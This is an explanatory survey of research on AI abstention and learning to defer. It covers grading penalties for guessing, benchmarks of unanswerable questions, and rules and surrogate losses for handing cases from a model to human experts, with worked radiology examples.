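The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. The first row is ordinary grading, which gives declining no more credit than a wrong answer. The last row is the hospital's rule from the previous section. With a penalty of 1, the guesser's score falls to 40 and the cautious model's stays at 60.

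Teachers and researchers who study hallucination have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues further propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, and doing so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. A single model can then adapt to each threshold, and testers can check whether its error rate falls as the threshold rises. When the penalty is hidden, each developer has to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model will be best under every penalty.

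The argument shows how a model can maximise its score on these tests, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A penalty also works only if the model has a usable estimate of p, and some evidence suggests that training can damage that estimate. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers.

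One direct way to measure guessing is to divide a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. The guesser above scores 100% and the cautious model scores 0%. But this measure ignores how much a model knows. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other five also scores 100%. One that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40 scores 50%, though its users receive eight times as many wrong answers.

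### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models handle questions that have no answer, which is a different problem from not knowing an answer that exists. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A reliable model should ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

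The researchers, at Meta, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary fact or make it unclear what the user wants. The researchers made standard mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little.

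Abstention performance ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Model size hardly mattered, as versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Training models to write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, which made up much of their training. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or declined. The written reasoning often included doubts about a question but still ended in a definite answer, sometimes after the model had made up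 the missing fact.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding verifiably correct answers during training makes models worse at abstaining. They examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Learning from example answers and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, though it made the models worse at noticing missing facts. Abstention then fell in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. This reward resembles the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, but it shapes the model directly.

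If the reward is to blame, the model may still have the information it needs to abstain correctly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this, finding that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing the situations that call for abstention, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with no significant increase in needless refusals, but they doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness. The newest models in their comparison date from early 2025, several generations behind those of late 2026, so the 24% drop may not hold for later reasoning models.

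### When new cases differ from the old ones

Rabanser and Papernot also tested image classifiers on photographs with increasing amounts of artificial damage, and on tissue images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the test images differed more from the training data, the models fell further behind a perfect ranking. They made more of their errors with high confidence, and a threshold cannot catch those errors.

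*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) varied how much evidence a model received. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an old Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. It first saw up to 18 still frames from each video. When it answered nearly every question, it was wrong 23.6% of the time. With a stricter confidence threshold, it answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong.

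Ortiz then cut the evidence to six frames and kept the questions and the threshold the same. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and probabilities taken from its internal calculations were also insensitive to the cut. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it is given.

The result is less bleak than that conclusion suggests. The error rate on answered questions remained about 9%, so the threshold still served its main purpose of limiting those errors. It is also unclear how far confidence should have fallen, because a third of the questions asked for simple descriptions and may be answerable from a single frame.

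Coverage dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%. A similar drop in a hospital would increase the radiologist's share of the films from 36% to 46%, and someone watching only the model's error rate would not notice.

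## How does the rule change when a fallible human takes the case?

Chow's rule assigns the same cost, d, to every film the model withholds. If a radiologist then labels the film, the cost depends on how likely the radiologist is to get it wrong, which varies from film to film. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for this situation.

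### The system loss

Mozannar and Sontag count the errors of the model and the human together. Let r be 1 if the rejector passes a film to the radiologist and 0 if the model answers. The system loss is then the average over all films of

(1 − r) × [1 if the model is wrong] + r × [1 if the radiologist is wrong].

On a film with features x, the expected loss is 1 − m(x) if the model answers and 1 − h(x) if the radiologist does. The decision on one film doesn't affect any other, so the system makes the fewest errors by taking the smaller of the two each time. It should defer when 1 − h(x) is no more than 1 − m(x), which means when

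h(x) ≥ m(x).

Here m(x) is the true probability of the most probable label, which the model gives whenever it answers.

If deferring incurs a constant loss c on every film, the rule becomes Chow's, with d equal to c. So if a radiologist is right on 90% of every kind of film, the threshold should be fixed at 90%. Once the radiologist's accuracy varies, a fixed threshold can be too high for some films and too low for others. Suppose the hospital sets it at 80%.

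| Model right | Radiologist right | Decision at the 80% threshold | Best decision | Errors per 100 films: threshold | Errors per 100 films: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Defer | Answer | 40 | 30 |
| 90% | 97% | Answer | Defer | 10 | 3 |

Moving the threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough for the model to answer the first kind of film also makes it answer the second.

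### Fees and limits on human time

The rule so far leaves out the radiologist's time. Mozannar and Sontag account for it with a penalty c(x), measured in errors, for each case the human takes. The system should then defer only when h(x) − m(x) is at least c(x). Suppose the model's accuracy on a film is 90% and the radiologist's is 97%. If the hospital would accept up to 20 readings to prevent one error, the penalty is 0.05 and the film still goes to the radiologist. If it would accept only ten, the penalty is 0.1 and the model keeps the film.

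With several experts, the system adds each one's fee to their expected error and picks the expert with the smallest total. Suppose a senior radiologist errs on 5% of some kind of film and charges 0.08, while a junior one errs on 12% and charges 0.02. The totals are 0.13 and 0.14, so the senior radiologist should take the film. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this rule to systems that can also buy information for the expert. If retrieving an earlier scan costs 0.01 and cuts the junior's error rate to 8%, the junior's total falls to 0.11, below the senior's 0.13.

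Even with a fee for each deferred case, a rule can defer more cases than people have time to review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud detection, where analysts may be able to check only about 5% of purchases. If the analysts were always better than the model, a rule that considers one purchase at a time would send them every purchase.

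Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, when humans can take at most a share b of the cases, the best policy defers a case if the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold that depends on b. If every error counts equally, the difference in loss is h(x) − m(x). The hospital should therefore rank films by that gap and defer from the top of the list until it reaches the limit or the gap falls to zero. If it deferred a film with a smaller gap in place of one with a larger gap, swapping the two would reduce expected errors without adding work.

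Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films of five kinds, and the radiologist can read 200 of them.

| Kind | Films | Model right, m(x) | Radiologist right, h(x) | Gap, h(x) − m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| B | 100 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| C | 100 | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| D | 100 | 90% | 97% | +7 points |
| E | 600 | 98% | 96% | −2 points |

| Films the radiologist labels | Expected errors |
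|---|---|
| None | 117 |
| All | 112 |
| The 200 on which the model is least confident (A and B) | 122 |
| The 200 with the largest gap (C and D) | 95 |
| Every film with a positive gap (A, C and D), ignoring the limit | 90 |

Ranking films by the model's confidence gives worse results than either the model or the radiologist gets alone. It uses up the radiologist's time on films that are hard for both.

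At the limit of 200 films, time to read one more would prevent 0.05 errors, the gap on a film of kind A. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, describe this as a shadow price. A limit on human time has the same effect as a fee for using it. In the example, any fee between 0.05 and 0.07 would select the same 200 films. They also consider fixed quotas, under which humans must take a set share of cases even where the model is better. With a quota of 400 films, the radiologist should read kinds A, C and D and 100 films of kind E, on which the radiologist is only slightly worse than the model. This gives 92 expected errors.

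Limits can also change after the system is running. Ponomarev (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, ranks cases by the expected benefit of handing them over, so the hospital can change the number it defers without retraining the rejector. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for keeping cases waiting, so a film worth deferring when the queue is short may not be worth deferring when it is long. If the system must satisfy a fairness requirement as well as a limit on human work, ranking by h(x) − m(x) may no longer be optimal. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derive the optimal rule for such combinations.

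### When does the split beat both parties?

With no limit or fee, the split improves on the model through the films it defers, and on the radiologist through the films the model keeps. In the example, deferring kinds A, C and D saves 27 errors compared with the model alone, and leaving B and E to the model saves 22 compared with the radiologist alone. Both savings are positive only if each party is better on some films. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that no split can beat the better of the two if one party is at least as good on every kind of case, or if both have constant error rates.

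Average accuracy does not determine whether the gap changes sign or how large it is. Donahue and colleagues imagine a doctor and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2. In the table, the perfect split gives each type to whichever party is better at it. The last column assumes a less reliable arrangement, in which the better party's error gets three-quarters of the weight and the other's one-quarter.

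| Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Perfect split | Three-quarters weight on the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 1.48 and 0.02 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The averages are the same in all three rows. In the first, a perfect split beats the algorithm's 0.5, but the imperfect one does not. In the second, the differences are larger, so the split beats the algorithm even with some misallocation. In the third, both parties do worse on type 1, yet the split works just as well as in the second because the doctor is still far better on type 2.

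Overlapping errors are a bigger problem when nobody knows how good the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied people who blend a model's forecast with their own, rather than systems that defer cases to a human. These people know only that the model's forecast has some positive relation to the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the model a little weight is certain to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the model must be more accurate, or the human less accurate, for that guarantee to hold. On forecasting and social science benchmarks, they found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

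Even when both parties report calibrated confidence, combining their judgments may not improve accuracy. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

Suppose the model gives 80% confidence on every film and is right on 80% of them. The radiologist reports 90% confidence on half the films and 70% on the rest, and is right that often. A rule that follows the more confident party sends the first half to the radiologist and leaves the second half to the model. But the model's 80% could be an average of 98% on the first half and 62% on the second. In that case the system is right on only 76% of films, although each party alone is right on 80%, and the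 opposite allocation would be right on 84%. The optimal rule avoids this mistake because it compares the two parties' actual accuracy on films with the same features, which can't be determined from calibrated confidence alone.

### What the radiologist knows and the film does not show

A radiologist who has information that isn't in the films can outperform any model that sees only the films, however much training data the model has. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a test of whether experts add anything that no algorithm could extract from the features.

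The rejector does not have this information either, so it has to go by the radiologist's average accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 85% of some kind of film. The radiologist has seen an earlier scan for 30% of these patients and is right on 99% of them, but on only 75% of the others. Then

h(x) = 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.822,

which is below 0.85, so the model keeps all the films. If the rejector could tell which patients had an earlier scan, and the model was equally accurate on both groups, deferring only those patients would raise accuracy to 89.2%. The hospital could achieve this by telling the rejector whether a scan exists, even if it can't share the scan itself.

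Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for groups of cases that a set of models cannot tell apart, and checked whether human judgment was informative within them. They compared three radiologists with eight models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But on 148 of the films, all eight models predicted a collapse, so their predictions did not separate patients with a collapse from those without one. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without a collapse and detected 84% of those with one. A rejector could find this group without side information by checking whether all the models predicted a collapse.

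This is weaker evidence for deferral than it appears. The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. Each model therefore made 42 errors, while the radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. Deferring the whole group to a radiologist would have prevented at most one error. The radiologist with the 42.9% figure avoided 18 false alarms but missed 17 collapses, which is a clear gain only if false alarms do more harm than missed collapses. The radiologists also saw only the films, so the result shows that they read them differently from the models, but does not show how much real side information would add.

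### The first experiments

Two studies tested the idea before Mozannar and Sontag published their rule. In one of them, Madras and colleagues simulated human decision-makers with neural networks that received one more piece of information than the model. One task was to predict which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. The other was to predict from health records whether a patient scored above zero on an index of serious illness. The simulated humans erred on 24% of the defendants and 16% of the patients, compared with 29% and 21% for the models.

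Madras and colleagues made their simulated human inconsistent by flipping each answer about younger defendants and male patients with 30% probability. This made the human less accurate overall than the model. A system trained to defer learned to defer more cases from the groups where the human was still reliable, and the best such systems beat both the model and the human. On the COMPAS data, accuracy rose until the system had deferred about 40% of cases. The first 10% of cases that an ordinary rejector deferred were not much better chosen than the last 10%.

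These conditions were favourable. The human's weakness depended on age or sex, which the rejector could see. The extra information about defendants was whether they had reoffended violently, which revealed the answer for everyone who had. The experiment shows that a system can learn to avoid a human's weaknesses if they are visible in the data, but it can't show how often real experts have such weaknesses.

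*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with real doctors at deciding from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes had eye damage that needed a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a diagnosis, which served as the correct answer. The doctors' average error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%, but the doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on about 5% of the photographs.

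Raghu and colleagues trained two further networks, one to predict where the doctors would err and one to predict where the algorithm would. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was largest. The doctors' total number of readings stayed fixed, so automating half the photographs would leave two readings for each of the others, with the majority deciding. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Some of that improvement came from second opinions, so it doesn't measure what deferring to a single doctor would achieve.

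The ranking also identified a group, made up of 44% of the photographs, on which the algorithm made no errors. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone reduced that group to 35%. A hospital that considered a machine's error much worse than a doctor's could still automate such a group. But the size of an error-free group depends heavily on one or two cases. On a second set of photographs, two mistakes early in the ranking for one of the three trained versions cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

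Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the actual difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's error rates, which reduced errors considerably more than ranking by the predicted difference did. Better predictions could recover part of that improvement, but probably not all, because the ranking by actual difference used the agreed diagnoses, which a rejector never has for a new patient.

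## How is a model trained to defer?

The best rule defers a film when h(x) is at least m(x), but the hospital knows neither number. It has only old films, each with a true diagnosis and the radiologist's label. The direct approach would be to choose the classifier and rejector that together make the fewest errors on those films.

Neural networks can't learn by minimising the number of errors directly. Training changes a network in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, but a small step rarely changes the number of errors. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%, a step that raises the 40% to 41% is progress, but the number of errors stays the same. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that responds to small steps. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct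 label, which falls from 0.92 to 0.89 in this example.

A model that minimises a surrogate loss may still make the wrong decisions. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it gives the best possible decisions, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

### Separate and joint training

The simplest method avoids the problem by training two ordinary models. One labels films, and the other predicts from a film whether the radiologist will be right. The system then gives each film to the labeling model or the radiologist, whichever has the higher estimated accuracy. Raghu and colleagues did this with photographs of the retina. Mozannar and Sontag accept that separate training is consistent, because both estimates become exact with enough data and flexible enough models.

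They object that the classifier learns as if it had to label every film. In their example, there are two groups of patients, and the classifier can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. The human labels the larger group perfectly, but no straight line can separate that group. A line works well in the smaller group. Training the classifier on everyone produces a compromise line that suits neither group. Joint training can instead fit the classifier's line to the smaller group alone and use the rejector's line to send the larger group to the human.

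Suppose there are 600 patients in the larger group and 400 in the smaller, and the compromise line classifies 70% of each group correctly. If the human takes the larger group, the separately trained system makes 120 errors on the smaller one. The jointly trained system uses a line fitted to the smaller group, and if that line is right on 98% of those patients, the system makes only eight errors.

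This advantage exists because the classifier is too simple for the whole task. A more flexible classifier could fit both groups, but it would need more data, and some cases in the larger group may be impossible to label without the human's side information.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with one output for each label and one more for "defer". The outputs are positive and sum to 1. (The network exponentiates its raw scores and divides each by the total, an operation called softmax.) At the end, the system takes whichever action has the largest output. Let p_y be the output for the film's correct label and p_D the output for deferral. The loss on one film is

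−ln p_y − [1 if the radiologist is right, otherwise 0] × ln p_D.

The first term rewards the network for finding the correct label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on films that the radiologist labelled correctly.

To find the minimum, consider all films with the same features x. Let q_k be the true probability of label k among them. The average loss is

−(q₁ ln p₁ + … + q_K ln p_K) − h ln p_D.

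Each logarithm has a weight, and the weights q₁, …, q_K and h add up to 1 + h. When the outputs must sum to 1, a sum of this kind is smallest if each output is proportional to its weight. (At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must make no difference, so the ratio of weight to output must be the same for all of them.) Hence

p_k = q_k / (1 + h) and p_D = h / (1 + h).

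The outputs all share a denominator, so they are in the same order as the q's and h. The deferral output is therefore the largest exactly when h exceeds m(x), the largest q. This is the optimal rule, so the loss is consistent.

Suppose a film has a 70% chance of showing a mass and a 30% chance of being clear, and the radiologist is right on 80% of such films.

| | Mass | Clear | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
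| True probability of being right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Output of a perfectly trained network | 0.389 | 0.167 | 0.444 |

The largest output is 0.444, so the system defers. If h were 0.6, the outputs would be 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the model would answer "mass".

Mozannar and Sontag also let the designer reduce the weight of the first term on films that the radiologist labelled correctly. If that weight is zero, the loss doesn't reward the network for labelling those films itself, which pushes the classifier to specialise in the rest. They tested this on 200 randomly generated two-group problems with a simulated human. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average with the weight at zero, but only matched it with the full weight. The loss is provably consistent only at full weight, so achieving this gain meant giving up that guarantee.

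### The experiments of 2020

Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories. Their simulated expert was always right on some categories and guessed at random on the others. When the expert knew five categories and there were only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and separate training 62.33%. With the full set of 50,000 images, joint training's advantage was about one percentage point, averaged across experts of different strengths. They attribute the larger gap mainly to the smaller amount of data, since separate training has to fit two networks.

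They also tried the older loss that Madras and colleagues had used, which averages the model's loss and the human's. The resulting system never deferred. On the training images, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the simulated human's stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse.

Another test used human labels from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 crowdworkers labeled each of 10,000 photographs. For each photograph, Mozannar and Sontag drew one of these labels at random to represent an average worker's answer, so the "expert" was a composite of many people. Most of the training images had no human labels, so for those they used predictions of whether the expert would be right. The jointly trained system was right on 96.29% of the test images and the separately trained one on 95.09%.

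The composite expert alone was right on 95.22% of the images, and only the jointly trained system beat it. But that system deferred 48% of the images, while the separately trained one deferred 21%, so some of the difference may come from asking the expert more often. In a test on offensive tweets, also with simulated experts, the two methods were about equally accurate.

### Reading the human's accuracy from the outputs

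A hospital may want an estimate of h(x) itself, for example to find out how risky the deferred films are. For a perfectly trained network, p_D = h / (1 + h), which rearranges to

h = p_D / (1 − p_D).

In the example, 0.444 / 0.556 gives back 0.8.

The deferral output should never exceed 0.5, the value for a radiologist who is never wrong. But the network's design doesn't enforce that limit. If training ends with a deferral output of 0.6, the formula gives a human accuracy of 150%. That estimate is meaningless, though the system may still make the right decision, because the decision depends only on which output is largest.

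In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The implied human accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding those values down to 100% doesn't solve the problem, because a value of 100% would mean that the expert cannot be wrong on those images.

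Their solution is to turn each output into a separate yes-or-no question. For each label the network estimates the probability that the label is correct, and one further output estimates the probability that the human is right. Each raw score s becomes a probability through 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss for a single film adds up

- ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for the correct label, which falls as its score rises;
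- ln(1 + eˢ) for every other label, which falls as its score drops;
- for the human's score, the first expression if the human was right and the second if not.

This "one-vs-all" loss is also consistent. A perfectly trained network would give 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 in the example, with no conversion needed. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between estimated and actual human accuracy fell from 7.58% to 3.01%. However, the network estimates each label's probability separately, so the label probabilities may not sum to 1.

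Verma and Nalisnick blamed softmax for the impossible values, but the cause is broader. The 2020 loss treats deferral as one more label, interchangeable with the others. But the labels exclude one another, so their probabilities must sum to 1, whereas the human's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever the label probabilities are. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proved that every consistent loss that treats deferral this way has the same defect, with or without softmax.

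They keep softmax for the labels and calculate the human's accuracy separately. Let e_k be the exponentiated score for label k, and e_D the one for deferral. Then

probability of label k = e_k / (sum of e over the labels),

human accuracy = e_D / (e_D + sum of e over the labels − largest e among the labels).

Suppose the exponentiated scores are 7 for "mass", 3 for "clear" and 12 for deferral. The label probabilities are then 70% and 30%, and the human's estimated accuracy is 12 / (12 + 10 − 7), or 80%. The 2020 formula would have given 12 / 10, or 120%. Subtracting the largest label score also ensures that the human's estimated accuracy exceeds the top label's probability exactly when the deferral score is the highest, so the estimates always agree with the decision.

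Cao and colleagues compared the losses on ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs that people had labelled.

| Loss | System error | Coverage | Average gap between estimated and actual human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with deferral as an extra label (2020) | 15.1% | 26% | 22.9% |
| One-vs-all (2022) | 14.2% | 22% | 11.6% |
| Softmax with separate human accuracy (2023) | 12.6% | 39% | 8.1% |

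Training with the newest loss led to fewer errors and fewer deferred images. The dataset has only about 1,200 photographs, so the differences in system error are uncertain, but the improvement in the estimates of human accuracy is large.

### A perfect split can be hard to find

The consistency guarantee applies only when the model is flexible enough to represent the best rule. It doesn't apply in the two-group example, where the model can draw only straight lines. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) generated data for which some pair of straight lines, one for the classifier and one for the rejector, makes no errors. None of the earlier methods they tried found a nearly perfect pair.

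Linear models still matter in practice. Training a model to defer requires cases with both a true label and a human's label. These cases are expensive to collect, and simple models need fewer of them. Developers also often take a large network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layer, which is linear.

Without deferral, finding a line that separates two classes is easy whenever one exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard with deferral, which adds a second line to separate the cases left to the human from the rest. Even if a perfect pair of lines exists, no algorithm with a reasonable (polynomial) running time can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

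The proof shows that a fast method for deferral would also solve an older problem, which complexity theorists had already shown to be hard. In that problem, a case is positive only if it lies on the positive side of both of two unknown lines, and the task is to find the lines. This becomes a deferral problem if the human answers "negative" to every case. The rejector can then defer every case on the negative side of one line, where "negative" is always correct, and the classifier can use the other line to label the rest correctly. This pair makes no errors, so an algorithm that could quickly find good pairs for deferral would solve the older problem as well.

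The result concerns the worst case, and moderately sized problems can still be solved exactly. Mozannar and colleagues express the task as an integer program, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training film, t is 1 if the classifier is wrong and r is 1 if the system defers. The classifier's error counts only if the system doesn't defer, which would normally require the product t × (1 − r). Solvers handle products poorly, so the program replaces this one with the larger of 0 and t − r, which has the same value in all four cases. The program then minimises

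the sum over all films of max(0, t − r) + r × [1 if the radiologist is wrong],

with further constraints that tie t and r to the positions of the two lines. The hospital can add a limit on the share of deferred films as one more constraint. The method becomes slow on large datasets.

For larger problems they offer a new surrogate loss:

−2 ln(p_y + [1 if the radiologist is right, otherwise 0] × p_D).

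When the radiologist is right, this loss is low if the network either gives the correct label or defers, whereas the 2020 loss penalizes the network unless it does both. Suppose that, in this case, the network puts 0.99 on deferral and 0.005 on the correct label. The new loss is 0.01 and the 2020 loss is 5.31, almost all of it a penalty for failing to label a film that the radiologist will handle. With the new loss, the classifier can therefore ignore films that the radiologist labels well, as the two-group example requires.

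The new loss is realizable-consistent, which means that if the family of models contains a pair that makes no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the minimum can be hard to reach. Training may get stuck in dips in the loss surface, although it reached zero error in the linear tests where a perfect pair existed.

In another simulation, no perfect pair existed, and the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The integer program had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the 2020 loss, which was the best of the older methods. On real datasets, the new loss was competitive with the best alternative but not clearly better.

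A classifier that has specialised by learning to ignore the films it defers may classify those films very poorly, which matters if the radiologist is away. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary classification loss on all films, but the combined loss is no longer realizable-consistent.

They could not establish whether the new loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They start by rewriting the system loss. Let c be the cost of deferring a film, which is 0 if the radiologist is right and 1 if not, or something in between if the hospital also charges a fee and rescales the total. The loss on a film equals

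c × [1 if the system's action is not the correct label] + (1 − c) × [1 if it is neither the correct label nor deferral].

A correct label costs 0, a wrong label costs c + (1 − c) = 1, and deferral costs c, as they should. Replacing each bracket with a smooth function Ψ gives a whole family of surrogate losses:

c × Ψ(p_y) + (1 − c) × Ψ(p_y + p_D).

If Ψ is the negative logarithm and there is no fee, this loss is the same as the 2023 loss except for the factor of 2. If Ψ(p) = 1 − p, the loss has both kinds of consistency for any cost between 0 and 1.

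That second choice has a drawback. For the film with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, the average loss is 1 − 0.7p₁ − 0.3p₂ − 0.8p_D. It reaches its minimum of 0.2, the system's true error rate, when p_D is 1 and the other outputs are 0. The decision to defer is correct, but the hospital can no longer read the radiologist's 80% accuracy from the outputs.

Both guarantees apply at the minimum of the surrogate loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong also prove bounds for training that stops short of this minimum, which limit how far the system's error can be from the best in the chosen family of models. These bounds include a term that can remain positive even when a perfect pair exists, so they do not imply realizable consistency. The guarantees also don't settle what happens when a limited family contains no perfect pair, which is the usual situation in practice. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making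 via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists this among the field's open problems, since even a consistent loss can then lead to a poor solution.

### Training a rejector around a fixed model

If the hospital has bought its classifier and cannot change it, joint training isn't possible. The hospital can instead use two-stage training, which trains only the rejector. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that the optimal rule keeps its form but uses the accuracy of the hospital's existing classifier, which may be well below that of the best possible one.

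*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) treats the fixed model as one more expert. The rejector chooses among the model and the humans, and incurs the penalty attached to its choice. Earlier losses for two-stage training were realizable-consistent only if the penalty for choosing each expert was constant. The 2025 losses are also realizable-consistent when the penalty depends on whether the expert is right. This result needs few assumptions with one model and one human, and further assumptions with more experts.

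Two-stage training prevents the classifier from specialising. In the two-group example, the classifier would already have its compromise line before the rejector was trained, and no rejector could repair its errors on the smaller group if the human was also poor there. However, the classifier remains usable on every film, and the hospital can train a new rejector when the radiologists change without retraining the classifier.

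Developers still use both ways of modelling the expert. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) includes one neural network that explicitly predicts whether the expert will be correct and another that learns directly whether to defer, using a deferral loss from Mao and colleagues.

### Several experts

The 2020 loss extends easily to several radiologists. The network gets one deferral output for each, and the loss adds a logarithmic term for each radiologist who is right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can harm training even though the loss stays consistent.

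All the outputs now share a denominator of 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80% of the films in the example. The denominator is 3.4, and the outputs are 0.206 for "mass", 0.088 for "clear" and 0.235 for each radiologist. The system still defers, but the gap between deferring and answering "mass" has shrunk from 0.055 to 0.029, so a small training error is more likely to reverse the decision. A film also counts more in training when more experts label it correctly, so one that all three get right has four times the weight of one that they all get wrong. Adding a radiologist who always agrees with an existing one therefore changes what the classifier learns, even though they add no new information.

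One earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert. This keeps the weights under control, but training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts. An expert whose score starts slightly lower may never catch up, so the system can lose a specialist who is needed only for rare cases. The linear loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong has a different weakness, because it rewards the total output on the correct label and all the correct experts without ranking the options within that group.

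Montreuil and colleagues separate the estimates completely. A softmax gives the label probabilities, and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert estimates whether that expert will be right. The loss adds an ordinary classification loss to a weighted yes-or-no loss for each expert. A perfectly trained network gives 0.7 and 0.3 for the labels and 0.8 for each of the three radiologists, and the system picks the option with the highest value. Adding a radiologist doesn't change the other targets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, this loss did better than the extended 2020 loss in all 36 comparisons with the same experts, network design and random starting point.

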